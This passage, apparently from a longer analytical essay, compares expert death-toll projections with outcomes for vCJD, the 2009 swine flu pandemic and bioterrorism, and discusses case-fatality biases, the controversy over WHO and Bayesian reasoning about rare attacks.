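FWi's *CJD toll likely to be lower* (2000) reported that in January 2000 Anderson's group, then at Oxford, calculated a maximum of 14,000 cases, provided that cases did not exceed their current rate for another year. But deaths peaked that year, at 28. In August the group published a new range of 63 to 136,000 deaths in Nature, with Azra Ghani as first author. Newby and Thomas point out that the group got more than 100,000 deaths only by assuming an average incubation period about as long as the average British lifespan. With an average of 30 years, the same model gave fewer than 2,900 deaths.

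Two teams published much lower figures in late 2001. The London School first set a limit of several thousand deaths, which a rival group of epidemiologists quickly called too optimistic, according to Infection Control Today's *New Study \`Optimistically' Estimates vCJD Death Toll*. A month later, Alain-Jacques Valleron and colleagues in France and Britain predicted about 205 deaths in total, with a 95% chance of no more than 403. They were the first to use the victims' ages, which averaged 28. They assumed that children under 15 were the most susceptible and that the incubation period was about 17 years. Cousens said in Innovations Report's *BSE's epidemic proportions* that he was surprised they could be so certain.

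The next projection was higher again because it added sheep as a possible source of infection. Sheep had eaten the same feed as cattle, and in January 2002 Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London estimated how many people might die if sheep had caught BSE too. Wong, in *'Mad Cow' Sheep in Britain Could Increase the Human Death Toll*, describes three scenarios. In the mildest, BSE did not spread among sheep and made almost no difference to the toll. In the worst, it spread within and between flocks and raised the maximum toll to 150,000, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 for cattle alone. The lowest estimate was 110 deaths, according to FWi's *CJD from sheep could kill thousands*, and Ferguson said that his team had not tried to estimate how likely it was that sheep had BSE at all. The figure of 150,000 therefore applied only if BSE was spreading among sheep, and surveillance has never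 found a BSE epidemic in British sheep.

Annual vCJD deaths fell from 28 in 2000 to 20 in 2001 and 17 in 2002. *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK* (Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, April 2003) gave a best estimate of 40 further deaths up to 2080, with a 95% prediction interval of 9 to 540. The upper limit had been about 50,000 with data to the end of 2000, and about 7,000 with data to the end of 2001. Ghani and colleagues attribute the whole reduction to the fall in cases and the victims' stable ages. As in the invented example, a few years of decline ruled out huge epidemics that had still been possible given the early deaths alone.

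### Did the experts overshoot?

The table compares the projections with the number of deaths so far. Of the 57 people who died after 2002, three had caught vCJD from transfusions and one had a gene variant that the 2003 model did not cover, which leaves 53 to compare with its forecast.

| Projection | Likeliest value | Range | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newby and Thomas, from 1996 | 100–130 | up to a few hundred | 178 |
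| Cousens's team, 1997 | 1,000–10,000 | 75–80,000 | 178 |
| Anderson's group, 2000 | – | 63–136,000 | 178 |
| d'Aignaux and colleagues, 2001 | – | up to several thousand | 178 |
| Valleron's team, 2001 | 205 | up to 403 | 178 |
| Ferguson's team, 2002, with sheep | – | 110–150,000 | 178 |
| Ghani and colleagues, 2003, further deaths | 40 | 9–540 | 53 |

Every published range contained the outcome, but this is weak evidence of accuracy for the widest ones, since the top of the range in 2000 was more than 2,000 times the bottom. The outcome was also close to the bottom of these ranges, but that isn't good evidence of bias. No projection could be lower than the number of deaths already counted, so nearly all the uncertainty was on the upper side. The ranges of 2000 and 2002 also came from overlapping teams using much the same data, so they amount to little more than one observation.

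Much of the apparent exaggeration came from people who mistook upper bounds for forecasts. Infection Control Today wrote that Anderson's group had "estimated the death toll closer to 136,000", although the group's data were also consistent with 63 deaths. *British government warns variant CJD deaths may rise to 250,000* (Hyland, 2000, World Socialist Web Site) called 136,000 the "previous estimate" and reported that the government's worst case was now nearly twice as high. Ingham (2003), of Agence France-Presse, recalled that the epidemiologists had "triggered alarm" in 2000 by admitting how little they knew. Anderson told Prospect that "in a normal world we wouldn't have published" the range.

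The press was not solely to blame for the inflated figures. The 1,000 to 10,000 deaths that The Independent reported as probable in 1997 were 6 to 56 times too many, but Pattison himself gave the figure of half a million deaths. Later central estimates were much more accurate, with Valleron's 15% too high and the 2003 estimate 25% too low.

Newby and Thomas came closer to the actual death toll than anyone else in the 1990s, and they complained that the advisory committee had ignored them. But they assumed an incubation period of seven years, which was probably too short. Ghani and colleagues put the average at 12.6 years (95% confidence interval 8 to 35). A shorter incubation period makes the first deaths a larger share of the total, which is partly why Newby and Thomas's estimate was so low. Their success therefore doesn't show that the data already justified a low estimate. Even so, the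 committee's refusal to name a likely figure left ministers with only the worst case to plan around.

Nor can the response to the warnings after 1996 explain why the feared mass deaths did not occur. Most victims had caught vCJD in the 1980s, and the projections concerned people who were already infected. Newby and Thomas estimated that the measures introduced after March 1996 cost about £1 billion a year and could have saved only about ten lives, whereas the feed ban of 1988 had saved thousands and the offal ban of 1989 hundreds. These are critics' figures, but the ranking is plausible because the early bans took effect when far more infected meat was in circulation. The government therefore introduced the most useful precautions while it was telling the public there was almost nothing to fear.

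Blood is a partial exception. The health service began filtering white cells out of donated blood in 1999 and later stopped people who had received transfusions from donating. *New findings allay fears over large-scale epidemic of vCJD* (London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, 2007) describes a model in which public health measures cut the worst case for transfusion deaths from 900 to 300, or to about 50 if only biologically plausible scenarios were kept. Three people have died, all infected before the filtering began. That is too few cases to tell how many deaths the measures prevented.

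### Silent infections and other genetic groups

Pathologists have found far more people with signs of infection than have ever fallen ill. They looked for abnormal prion protein in appendixes removed for other reasons. An early result of 1 positive in 8,318 samples led Ghani and colleagues to run a second version of their 2003 forecast, which predicted 100 further deaths instead of 40 and raised the upper limit from 540 to 2,600. Adding this evidence made the central estimate less accurate, because the first version was 25% too low and the second was almost twice the actual number of further deaths.

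*Public health risks from subclinical variant CJD* recounts that the completed survey implied about 1 in 4,000 people carried the protein, and that a second, larger survey found 16 positives, or about 1 in 2,000. In a population of 60 million, 1 in 2,000 is 30,000 people, about 170 times the number who have died of vCJD. Robert Will, one of the doctors who first described the disease, suggested to Prospect that many carriers incubate it for so long that they will die of other causes.

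A third survey made the positives harder to interpret. Gill, Spencer and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence in Britain of abnormal prion protein in human appendices*, examined appendixes that should never have been exposed to BSE, because surgeons had removed them before 1980 or because the patients were born after 1996. They expected no positives. *Variant CJD*, a review of the disease 25 years on, reports 7 positives in 29,516 appendixes, or about 1 in 4,200, which was not statistically different from the rate in the second survey. Either people ate infected beef over a much longer period than previously thought, or some of the abnormal protein has nothing to do with BSE. If the second explanation is right, the number of silent infections could be much smaller than 30,000.

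Genes add to the uncertainty. At one point in the prion protein gene, people inherit either version M or version V from each parent. About 40% of white Britons are MM, 47% are MV and 13% are VV. Doctors have genotyped about 90% of patients with a definite diagnosis of vCJD, and all but one were MM. The exception was an MV patient who died in 2016, more than 25 years after the likely infection. Two of the three positive appendixes in the first survey came from VV people, although no VV person is known to have developed vCJD. VV people may be resistant to the disease, or it may take longer to develop in them. Kuru, a prion disease that spread among the Fore people of Papua New Guinea through funeral feasts, killed its last known victim in 2009, about half a century after the feasts stopped.

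Only one projection, from 2010, has clearly been too high so far. Roberts and colleagues give its median as 390 future cases and its 95% interval as 84 to 3,000. The high end depended on assuming that many silent carriers would help spread the disease. *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic* reports 167 UK deaths by the end of 2009, so there have been 11 since.

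Roberts and colleagues now estimate a 48% chance of no further cases and about a 5% chance of ten or more, with an average forecast of 2.7. Their deliberately pessimistic scenario, with very long incubation periods and higher susceptibility outside the MM group, produces about 65 cases, peaking in the 2030s. Even then, the total since 2009 would be only 76, below the bottom of the 2010 interval. They also think a second wave that large would probably have produced several cases by now.

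## The 2009 influenza pandemic: planning figures and the measured toll

In April 2009 laboratories confirmed human cases of a new strain of H1N1 influenza, soon known as swine flu, in Mexico and the United States. The virus reached Britain within days, and on 11 June WHO declared the first influenza pandemic in more than forty years. Britain's best-known planning figure for deaths was 142 times the number it later recorded, while the American one was 2.4 to 7.2 times a later official estimate. Officials presented both figures as scenarios to prepare for. The size of the overshoot depends heavily on the method of counting influenza deaths.

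### How Britain arrived at 65,000

*The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010) reviewed the British response for the UK's four health ministers. The government's 2007 plan had allowed for between 55,500 and 750,000 deaths. The top figure assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5% of them would die. A planning document published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) says that combining these figures "can be misleading", because illness and death rates are unlikely to both be so high, but it still recommends planning for 750,000 deaths. Hine heard that officials had written the 2007 plan mainly with H5N1 bird flu in mind and had given too little thought to a mild pandemic. Even the plan's lowest figure was about 120 times the 457 deaths that the UK had recorded by 18 March 2010.

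On 29 June 2009 SAGE, the committee of scientists that advises the British government in emergencies, urgently asked its modelling group for new planning figures. SAGE agreed them a week later and ministers published them on 16 July. They multiplied the largest number of people who might fall ill by the highest death rate among them:

19 million cases × 0.35% ≈ 65,000 deaths

The government cut the figure twice that autumn.

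| Published | Share of population ill | Share of the ill who die | Deaths | Ratio to recorded deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 50% | 2.5% | 750,000 | 1,600 |
| 16 July 2009 | 30% | 0.35% | 65,000 | 142 |
| 3 September 2009 | 30% | 0.1% | 19,000 | 42 |
| 22 October 2009 | 12% | – | 1,000 more | about 3 |

The last row compares 1,000 further deaths with the 320 that the UK recorded after 29 October.

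New data usually bring a worst case down even when forecasters are unbiased, as happened with vCJD, so three cuts in a row don't prove that the first figures were biased. A central estimate that kept falling would be better evidence of bias.

Several of Hine's interviewees raised a stronger objection to the modellers' method, which was that choosing the most pessimistic value for every quantity makes the combined scenario extremely unlikely. If there is a 10% chance of such a high illness rate and, independently, a 10% chance of such a high death rate, the chance of both is only 1%. The two rates may not even be independent. Britain had recorded ten deaths by 6 July. If 10,000 people had been ill, that was one death per 1,000 cases, but if 100,000 had been ill, it was one per 10,000. Evidence that the virus had already infected many people was therefore evidence that it rarely killed them.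 The combination was still possible, because the virus might become more dangerous by winter, as ministers feared.

England's chief medical officer, Sir Liam Donaldson, told journalists that the figure of 65,000 deaths was not a prediction. Some reported it responsibly, but Hine found that many people believed the government expected 65,000 deaths. A year later, The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* called warnings of 65,000 deaths in a worst case "far too pessimistic".

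The public had no official central estimate to compare with the worst case. Ministers wanted forecasts from the start, but their advisers told them on 27 April that there were too few data for reliable modelling. After the first wave the modellers produced forecasts, which Hine judged very accurate for the second wave, but the government kept publishing planning figures and never used the forecasts in public. Anyone who judges the experts by the published worst cases therefore misses their best forecasts. Hine recommended that the government regularly publish best estimates of spread and deaths.

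### The American scenario

On 24 August 2009 the White House released a report by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), a panel of leading scientists. Its scenario for the autumn and winter had 30–50% of Americans infected, as many as 1.8 million in hospital, and 30,000 to 90,000 dead (Kerley, Owens and Bass, 2009, *Up to Half of U.S. Population Could Get Swine Flu*). PCAST called the scenario plausible but "not a prediction" (Scientific American, *More than half of U.S. may get H1N1 this fall and winter*).

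Other experts expected fewer deaths. CIDRAP News' *CDC offers perspective on White House flu severity scenario* (2009) noted that federal officials had compared the virus's severity with that of seasonal influenza, which they said killed about 36,000 Americans a year. CBS News reported that Anne Schuchat of the CDC said PCAST's scenario was not necessarily the likeliest but that the agency had to plan for it. It also reported that in July the CDC had been planning around a slightly worse estimate.

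The scenario was also slightly out of date when it appeared. PCAST had sent *U.S. Preparations For 2009-H1N1 Influenza* (2009) to President Obama on 7 August, and newer data from the Southern Hemisphere suggested a milder pandemic. Discover's *This Week in Swine Flu* reported that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who had helped prepare the report, said that if he had to bet on the most likely number, he would go lower than 90,000.

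The CDC later estimated that 61 million Americans had fallen ill and 12,500 had died between April 2009 and April 2010. PCAST's range for deaths was 2.4 to 7.2 times the CDC's estimate, or +0.38 to +0.86 on the log scale. The true overshoot was slightly larger, because the CDC's estimate includes deaths from the spring and summer, before the period PCAST described.

Vaccination explains very little of the difference. Borse, Shrestha and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Effects of Vaccine Program against Pandemic Influenza A(H1N1) Virus, United States, 2009–2010* that it prevented 200 to 500 deaths. Antiviral drugs, intensive care and school closures may have prevented more, but all these measures together would have had to save 17,500 lives to explain the gap between even the bottom of PCAST's range and the measured toll.

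### Why early fatality ratios mislead

By late April Mexico had reported 149 deaths among 878 suspected cases (17%), although laboratories had confirmed H1N1 in only 18 of the dead. The CDC's final estimates for the United States imply that about 0.02% of people who fell ill died, a rate more than 800 times lower than Mexico's early figure.

The case fatality ratio is deaths divided by cases. Presanis, De Angelis and colleagues (2009) explain in *The Severity of Pandemic H1N1 Influenza in the United States* why it is unreliable early in an epidemic. Doctors find the sickest patients first and miss most mild cases, which pushes the ratio up. But deaths lag behind cases, and some go unrecognised, which pushes it down.

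Suppose an influenza kills 1 in 1,000 of the people who fall ill, two weeks after their symptoms begin. Ten thousand people fall ill in the first week, 20,000 in the second, 40,000 in the third and 80,000 in the fourth. Of these 150,000 people, 150 will die, but only 30 have died by the end of the fourth week, all of them among the 30,000 who fell ill in the first two weeks. Doctors have tested mainly hospital patients and confirmed 3,000 cases. These include 120 of the 150 people who will die, 24 of whom are already dead.

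| Who is counted | Deaths | Cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who fell ill, with all their eventual deaths | 150 | 150,000 | 0.1% |
| Everyone who fell ill, with deaths so far | 30 | 150,000 | 0.02% |
| Confirmed cases, with all their eventual deaths | 120 | 3,000 | 4% |
| Confirmed cases, with deaths so far | 24 | 3,000 | 0.8% |

The delay alone makes the ratio five times too low and the missed mild cases alone make it 40 times too high, so together they make it eight times too high. With a slower disease or more thorough testing, the same two errors could make the ratio too low. Once cases stop rising, the error from the delay shrinks as the remaining deaths occur, but the error from missed mild cases remains unless someone looks for those cases.

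Laboratories confirmed only a small fraction of American cases in the first months of the 2009 pandemic. Reed, Angulo and colleagues (2009), in *Estimates of the Prevalence of Pandemic (H1N1) 2009, United States, April–July 2009*, estimated that there had been 1.8 million to 5.7 million cases by the end of July. Laboratories had confirmed 43,677, or one in every 41 to 131 of the estimated cases.

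A change in testing can also make a virus seem to become more dangerous. Until 20 May, about 3% of confirmed patients in Milwaukee were in hospital, but the share then rose to between 6% and 8%. Presanis and colleagues concluded that the city had begun testing fewer people with mild illness, and they left the later cases out of that part of their analysis.

To get around these problems, Presanis and colleagues estimated the risk of death in stages. They used surveys to estimate the share of people with symptoms who saw a doctor, Milwaukee's records for the share of those patients who were admitted to hospital, and New York's records for the share of hospital patients who died. Multiplying these shares, with corrections for missed cases, gave a death rate of 0.048% among people with symptoms (95% credible interval 0.026% to 0.096%). Dividing the world's confirmed deaths by its confirmed cases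 in September gave 1.5%, about 30 times as much. When they instead used a New York telephone survey to estimate the number of sick people, their estimate of the death rate fell by a factor of seven to nine. But the survey asked about flu-like illness, so some of the people counted may have had other infections.

The researchers expected that an autumn and winter wave of similar severity would kill somewhere between far fewer people than seasonal influenza does and slightly more. The CDC's later estimate was well inside that range. Lipsitch, one of the researchers, had contributed only months earlier to a scenario that was too high. The forecast was about right, but it was based on better data and was meant to answer a different question.

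Jessica Wong and colleagues collected 77 estimates of the fatality ratio from 50 studies in *Case Fatality Risk of Influenza A(H1N1pdm09)* (2013). The estimates ranged from less than 1 to more than 10,000 deaths per 100,000 people, mostly because the studies divided deaths by the number of people in different groups. Studies of laboratory-confirmed cases gave up to 13,500 deaths per 100,000, while studies that estimated everyone infected, including people without symptoms, gave between 1 and 10. *Pandemic Influenza (H1N1) 2009 Is Associated with Severe Disease in India* reported that 0.86% of pandemic cases in Pune, India, died. *Global Variability in Reported Mortality for Critical Illness* (Duggal, Pinto and colleagues, 2016) pooled studies from 50 countries and found that 31% of critically ill patients died. Each of these ratios could be correct for its own group, but a planner who multiplied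 the wrong one by the number of people expected to catch the virus could overestimate deaths a thousandfold.

### How many people died?

By the end of August 2010, countries had reported 18,449 laboratory-confirmed deaths to WHO. Most people who die of influenza are never tested, and the immediate cause of death is often a later bacterial infection or a worsening heart condition. Researchers therefore compare recorded deaths with the number expected at that time of year and estimate how much of the excess coincided with the spread of the virus.

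In *Global Mortality Estimates for the 2009 Influenza Pandemic from the GLaMOR Project*, Simonsen, Spreeuwenberg and colleagues estimated that the pandemic caused 123,000 to 203,000 respiratory deaths in the last nine months of 2009, or 7 to 11 times the confirmed count. They made estimates for 20 countries with about 35% of the world's population and extrapolated to the rest. An earlier estimate, cited in *Influenza Mortality in the United States, 2009 Pandemic*, was higher, at 284,500, mainly because it also included deaths from heart and circulatory disease.

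WHO funded the work by Simonsen and colleagues, and Simonsen had advised several vaccine and drug companies, so critics of WHO may distrust the result. But the researchers excluded deaths that doctors had attributed to heart disease, which lowered their total. One would also expect a large undercount when so few patients are tested.

The correction for missed deaths is smaller in countries that test more. *Estimating Influenza Deaths in Canada, 1992–2009* compares 428 confirmed deaths with a modelled total of 740. If Britain missed deaths at the same rate as Canada, its true toll was about 790, and the July worst-case planning figure was 82 times too high. If Britain missed about nine deaths in ten, the world average, the toll was roughly 4,600 and the figure was 14 times too high. The lower toll is more plausible, because Simonsen and colleagues found no statistically significant rise in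 respiratory deaths in the UK.

The American death toll is less certain. *Preliminary Estimates of Mortality and Years of Life Lost* (Viboud, Miller and colleagues, 2010) used methods similar to those for seasonal influenza. Its range was 7,500 to 44,100 deaths, according to Straight Statistics' *Flu deaths*. PCAST's scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 deaths was at least four times too high if the true number was near the bottom of that range, but if it was near the top, PCAST's lower figure was too low and its upper figure was about twice the actual toll.

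Inconsistent counting also made the pandemic look milder than an ordinary winter. British officials often said that seasonal influenza killed 12,000 people a year. Straight Statistics points out that this figure came from a statistical model, whereas the 457 pandemic deaths were individual deaths that doctors had attributed to the virus. Individual counts for England and Wales show 358 deaths from seasonal influenza over nine seasons and 370 from the pandemic in one year, although doctors were looking much harder for the pandemic virus.

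Simonsen and colleagues estimated that an average influenza season before the pandemic caused 148,000 to 249,000 respiratory deaths worldwide, slightly more than the pandemic did. But only 19% of the people who died in those seasons were under 65, compared with 62–85% in the pandemic. Many older people had some immunity, probably because they had been exposed to similar viruses earlier in life. If we assume that people who die before 65 lose roughly 40 years of life and older people lose roughly 10, the average person who died in the pandemic lost about twice as many years as the average person who died in a seasonal epidemic, which makes the pandemic worse than a typical season by that measure. In the United States, the years of life lost fell between those of a normal season and those of the 1968 pandemic, according to Straight Statistics. These losses are a good reason not to call the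 pandemic trivial, but they don't make the planning figures more accurate, because those figures were for deaths.

### The dispute over WHO

WHO's declaration had large financial consequences. Britain signed agreements with two vaccine makers in 2007. The Department of Health's *Independent Review of the Swine Flu Response* confirms that these agreements took effect when WHO moved to Phase 6, its highest alert level. Ministers then ordered 132 million doses, enough to vaccinate everyone in the country twice. One dose turned out to be enough for most people, and the government later negotiated a much smaller order.

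In June 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, a human rights body, accused WHO and national authorities of wasting public money and frightening people without good reason. Its rapporteur, the British MP Paul Flynn, criticised WHO for concealing who had advised it. The same month, Deborah Cohen and Philip Carter's BMJ investigation, *WHO and the Pandemic Flu "Conspiracies"*, reported that scientists who helped write WHO's 2004 guidance on pandemic drugs and vaccines had done paid work for companies that stood to profit from it, and that WHO had not published these ties. WHO was also keeping secret the names of the committee members who advised it on declaring the pandemic.

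Critics also accused WHO of changing the definition of a pandemic to make the declaration possible. In May 2009, a few weeks before the declaration, WHO had removed from a page on its website a description of pandemics as causing "enormous numbers of deaths and illness". WHO replied that its formal definition concerned how widely a virus had spread and had never included severity. Hine was told that WHO had been preparing the new alert phases, introduced in April 2009, for some time.

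WHO's director-general, Margaret Chan, denied that commercial interests had influenced her decisions. WHO said it had kept the names of the committee's members secret to protect them from outside pressure, and it published the names when the pandemic ended. Leung and Nicoll (2010), in *Reflections on Pandemic (H1N1) 2009 and the International Response*, also rejected the allegations of improper influence, though both worked for public health authorities that had taken part in the response.

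An international review committee, chaired by the American physician Harvey Fineberg, reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence that companies had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to. But it criticised WHO for keeping the membership of its emergency committee secret for so long, describing pandemics inconsistently and lacking a consistent way to measure severity. WHO had convened the review itself, which limits its value as an independent verdict, but other evidence also counts against the claim that advisers invented an emergency. By 17 June, almost 35,000 cases had been reported in 74 countries, so the virus plainly met a definition based on spread. When Chan declared the pandemic, she said she expected it to be of moderate severity, so she was not forecasting mass deaths. The undisclosed payments are more relevant to the earlier guidance, which encouraged governments to stockpile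 drugs and plan for vaccines.

British ministers bought so much vaccine because they feared a shortage more than a surplus. They told Hine that they did not know how the virus might change, so they were not comfortable ordering less than enough for everyone.

Fineberg knew the dangers of overreaction well, having written a critical history of the American swine flu campaign of 1976, *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978), with the political scientist Richard Neustadt. In January 1976 a swine influenza virus, different from the 2009 one, infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The health secretary, David Mathews, warned in a memo that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans that year. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population and had vaccinated more than 40 million people when it stopped in December. The virus had never spread beyond the base, but the vaccine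 had caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it.

Neustadt and Fineberg argued that officials in 1976 should have separated the decision to make the vaccine from the decision to use it, which would have given them time to see whether the virus spread. In 2009 Britain ordered its vaccine early but offered it first to about 13 million people in priority groups. By January 2010 the pandemic was fading, and the government's advisers saw no reason to extend vaccination to the rest of the healthy population.

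## Estimates of bioterrorism and biological weapons programmes

Forecasters of HIV, vCJD and influenza had case counts to work from, though the counts were poor. There have been very few cases of bioterrorism, the use of disease-causing organisms or toxins by terrorists. In 1984 members of a religious movement in Oregon gave 751 people food poisoning, and nobody died. In the autumn of 2001 someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, killing five people, the highest death toll on record for a bioterrorist attack. Between 1993 and 2015 American experts described attacks that could kill millions, and many thought a major attack likely within five or ten years, but none occurred. Assessors of secret weapons programmes badly underestimated the Soviet programme, the largest in history, and later reported an active Iraqi programme that did not exist.

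### Casualty scenarios

The most quoted casualty figure comes from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised the US Congress. *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) compared nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and estimated that a single aircraft spreading anthrax over an unprotected city could kill between 130,000 and 3 million people. The toll depended on the weather, with at most 460,000 deaths in the conditions least favourable to the attacker and at least 1 million in the most favourable. OTA called these estimates rough and the assumptions behind them "somewhat arbitrary". One was that the attacker could deliver the agent very efficiently. OTA was writing mainly about governments, and it noted that many more countries could build such weapons than were trying to.

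This was a conditional scenario, and nobody has carried out such an attack, so the estimate can't be checked against a real outcome. Some later writers treated it as more than a conditional scenario. Wilson's *Biological Terrorism* presented the range as a warning about a release upwind of Washington. The encyclopedia entry *Anthrax Biological Weapons* gives the toll as 1 million to 3 million, which is OTA's result for only the weather most favourable to an attack.

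Richard Danzig, a former US navy secretary, similarly wrote in the late 1990s that even a small amount of anthrax could kill hundreds of thousands of people in a city, depending on the weather and the means of delivery. The arms-control researcher Milton Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, replied that the same amount might also kill only a few people or none, and estimated that a much larger release would kill anywhere from 0 to 95,000. He also cited Stanford University modelling in which the effects of large releases varied over five orders of magnitude.

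Exercises made the threat more vivid. In June 2001 former senior officials played the US president and his advisers in Dark Winter, a simulated smallpox attack organised by a Johns Hopkins University centre and three other groups. The designers assumed that each infected person would infect ten others, whereas Leitenberg gives the historical average as three. If nothing slows the virus, one case leads to 10,000 new cases in the fourth round of transmission at a rate of ten, but only 81 at a rate of three. A rate of ten was still possible, since the first-round rate in outbreaks in Europe and North America after the Second World War was as high as 38, although the median was two.

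A pessimistic rate is reasonable in an exercise meant to put officials under strain, but Leitenberg objected that such rates guarantee disaster whatever the players do, so the exercise can't show whether a real response would work. He found signs that three government exercises on plague had used rates five to ten times the historical average. Audiences also tended to remember the disaster but not the assumptions behind it. According to the foreword to his study, the US government appropriated almost $30 billion to counter bioterrorism within four years, with virtually no analysis of the threat. Leitenberg thought inflated warnings might even be self-fulfilling, because they advertised biological weapons to the people most likely to misuse them.

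### Surveys and a forecast with a deadline

Other experts gave probabilities. In late 2004 and early 2005 Senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 security specialists, of whom 85 replied. Lugar (2005), in *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, stressed that it was "not meant to be a scientific poll". The median estimate of the risk of "a major biological terrorist attack that inflicts numerous fatalities" was 10% over the next five years and 20% over the next ten. The averages were higher, at 19.7% and 32.6%, because some answers were very high. Lugar also put the combined risk of a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological attack as high as 50% over five years and 70% over ten, but did not explain how he had combined the answers.

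Booker, Baxter and Scouras (2024), in *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, found that none of these attacks had happened and concluded that the experts had predicted poorly. Their own method gives little support to that conclusion. If the chance of a major biological attack had been 19.7% in every five-year period, there would have been about a 52% chance of no such attack in fifteen years. The lack of an attack would therefore be unsurprising if the experts were right, although Booker and colleagues liken odds of this kind to a coin toss. Answers to the ten-year question ranged from 0% to 100%, so a few people were plainly wrong, but the average answer implied a 67% chance that the decade would pass without a major biological attack.

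The survey's readers did more to exaggerate its results. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it, most of which left out Lugar's caveats. An appendix by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (2024) quotes one analysis that presented the 29.2% chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world as the chance of an attack on the United States. According to the same analysis, the upper end of the experts' answers would justify five times as much defensive spending as the lower end.

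In the spring of 2006, Foreign Policy magazine and the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, asked more than 100 foreign-policy experts how likely an attack on the scale of 11 September 2001 was in the United States. According to the organisers' article, 84% thought such an attack likely or certain within five years. The political scientist John Mueller gave a lower figure of 79% in *New Year Brings Good News on Terrorism* (The National Interest, 2012), with 70% answering "likely" and 9% "certain". The organisers' article also says that more than eight in ten expected such an attack within a decade, so the 84% may belong to a ten-year question.

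No such attack had happened by the end of 2011. The survey was about terrorism in general, and Dawn reported that 67% of the experts named suicide bombing as the most likely method, so it is only indirect evidence about bioterrorism. "Likely" could mean 60% or 90%, so the absence of an attack refutes only the ten or so experts who were certain. Mueller also reports that in late 2003 nearly three-quarters of a group of more than 200 executives and specialists wrongly expected a major strike on the United States before the end of 2004. Both groups answered within five years of the 2001 attacks and probably made the same mistake for the same reason, so the two surveys together are not much stronger evidence than either one alone.

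The boldest forecast came in December 2008 from a commission that Congress had set up to study weapons of mass destruction (WMD) and terrorism. It judged a terrorist attack with such a weapon "more likely than not" somewhere in the world by the end of 2013, unless the world acted "decisively and with great urgency" (Kellerhals, 2008, *Biological Terrorism Threat Is Increasing, Report Says*). The commission also thought terrorists were more likely to obtain and use a biological weapon than a nuclear one.

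The forecast was less alarming than it sounded. In *Statement of Senator Bob Graham, Chairman, and Senator Jim Talent, Vice-Chairman* (2008), the commission's leaders told the Senate that the forecast also covered chemical and radiological weapons, and that officials and outside experts believed no terrorist group could yet carry out a biological attack with mass casualties. Henry Sokolski, one of the commissioners, said in the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings* (2009) that the prediction depended on a government estimate under which the attack might be a "single letter bomb that might kill one or several people".

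The forecast narrowly failed even on that loose definition. In 2013 at least two Americans posted letters containing the toxin ricin to President Obama, but nobody died. Islamic State used mustard agent, a chemical weapon, in Syria in 2015, less than two years after the deadline. A forecast just above 50% has almost an even chance of failing, so this one miss is weak evidence about the commission's judgement.

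The WMD Commission could not fairly claim that its warning had prevented the attack it had forecast. In January 2010, with almost four years of the forecast period left, it repeated the forecast, gave the US government an F for its readiness to respond quickly to a biological attack, and reported that the urgent action it had called for had not happened (WMD Commission, 2010).

*Assessing the Bioweapons Threat* (Boddie, Watson and colleagues, *Science*, 2015) used the Delphi method, as WHO had for HIV, to examine how far experts disagreed. The paper called this kind of assessment "fraught with uncertainty", and its panel's estimates of the chance of a large attack within ten years covered almost the whole scale. When experts disagree that much, some will be badly wrong whatever happens, so the outcome can't show that experts in general lean towards alarm.

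### How little a quiet record proves

If an attack has the same chance p every year, the probability of n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. At a 10% yearly chance, the probability of twenty years without an attack is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. At a 1% yearly chance, it is 82%.

Bayes' theorem shows how much these figures should change someone's belief in each rate. The initial probability of each rate is multiplied by the probability of the quiet record at that rate, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. The table shows the results for someone who initially thought the two rates equally likely.

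| Yearly chance of attack | Belief before | Probability of 20 quiet years | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 12% | 6% | 13% |
| 1% | 50% | 82% | 41% | 87% |

The quiet years favour the lower rate by 6.7 to 1, which reduces this person's overall estimate of the yearly risk from 5.5% to about 2.2%. People who started with different views could still disagree, since someone who began 90% sure of the higher rate would still think it slightly more likely than not, at 57%.

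The record is little help in distinguishing between low rates of attack. Twenty years without an attack have a probability of 98% if the yearly chance is 0.1%, and 82% if it is 1%. Yet for an attack that would kill a million people, the expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year at the lower rate and 10,000 at the higher.

The Lugar survey's median estimate of 20% over ten years is equivalent to about 2.2% a year, and its average of 32.6% to about 3.9%. At those rates, the probability of two decades without a major biological attack would be 64% and 45% respectively. The absence of such an attack is therefore evidence against the highest estimates in the survey, but hardly any evidence against the typical one. Booker and colleagues made a similar update to the nuclear question, purely as an illustration, and the years without an attack reduced the average ten-year estimate only from 29.2% to 23.2%.

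These calculations assume that the risk stays constant and that what happens in one year doesn't affect the next. But better security may have reduced the risk while advances in biology increased it. The result also depends on when the count begins and which attacks it includes. The count of attacks since 1990 that killed many people is zero, but a count of all fatal attacks over the same period would include the anthrax letters.

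### Programmes that assessors missed, and one that did not exist

The Soviet Union ratified the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975, then secretly built what Leitenberg calls the largest biological weapons programme in history. American officials suspected a violation after an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some respected Western scientists found that plausible. The scale of the programme became clear only between 1989 and 1992, after a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain.

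Iraq began a covert biological weapons programme in 1974 and stockpiled weapons between 1988 and 1991. The countries that fought Iraq in 1991 feared that it had such weapons and vaccinated some of their troops, but they knew little about the programme's size. UN inspectors did not confirm the programme until 1995.

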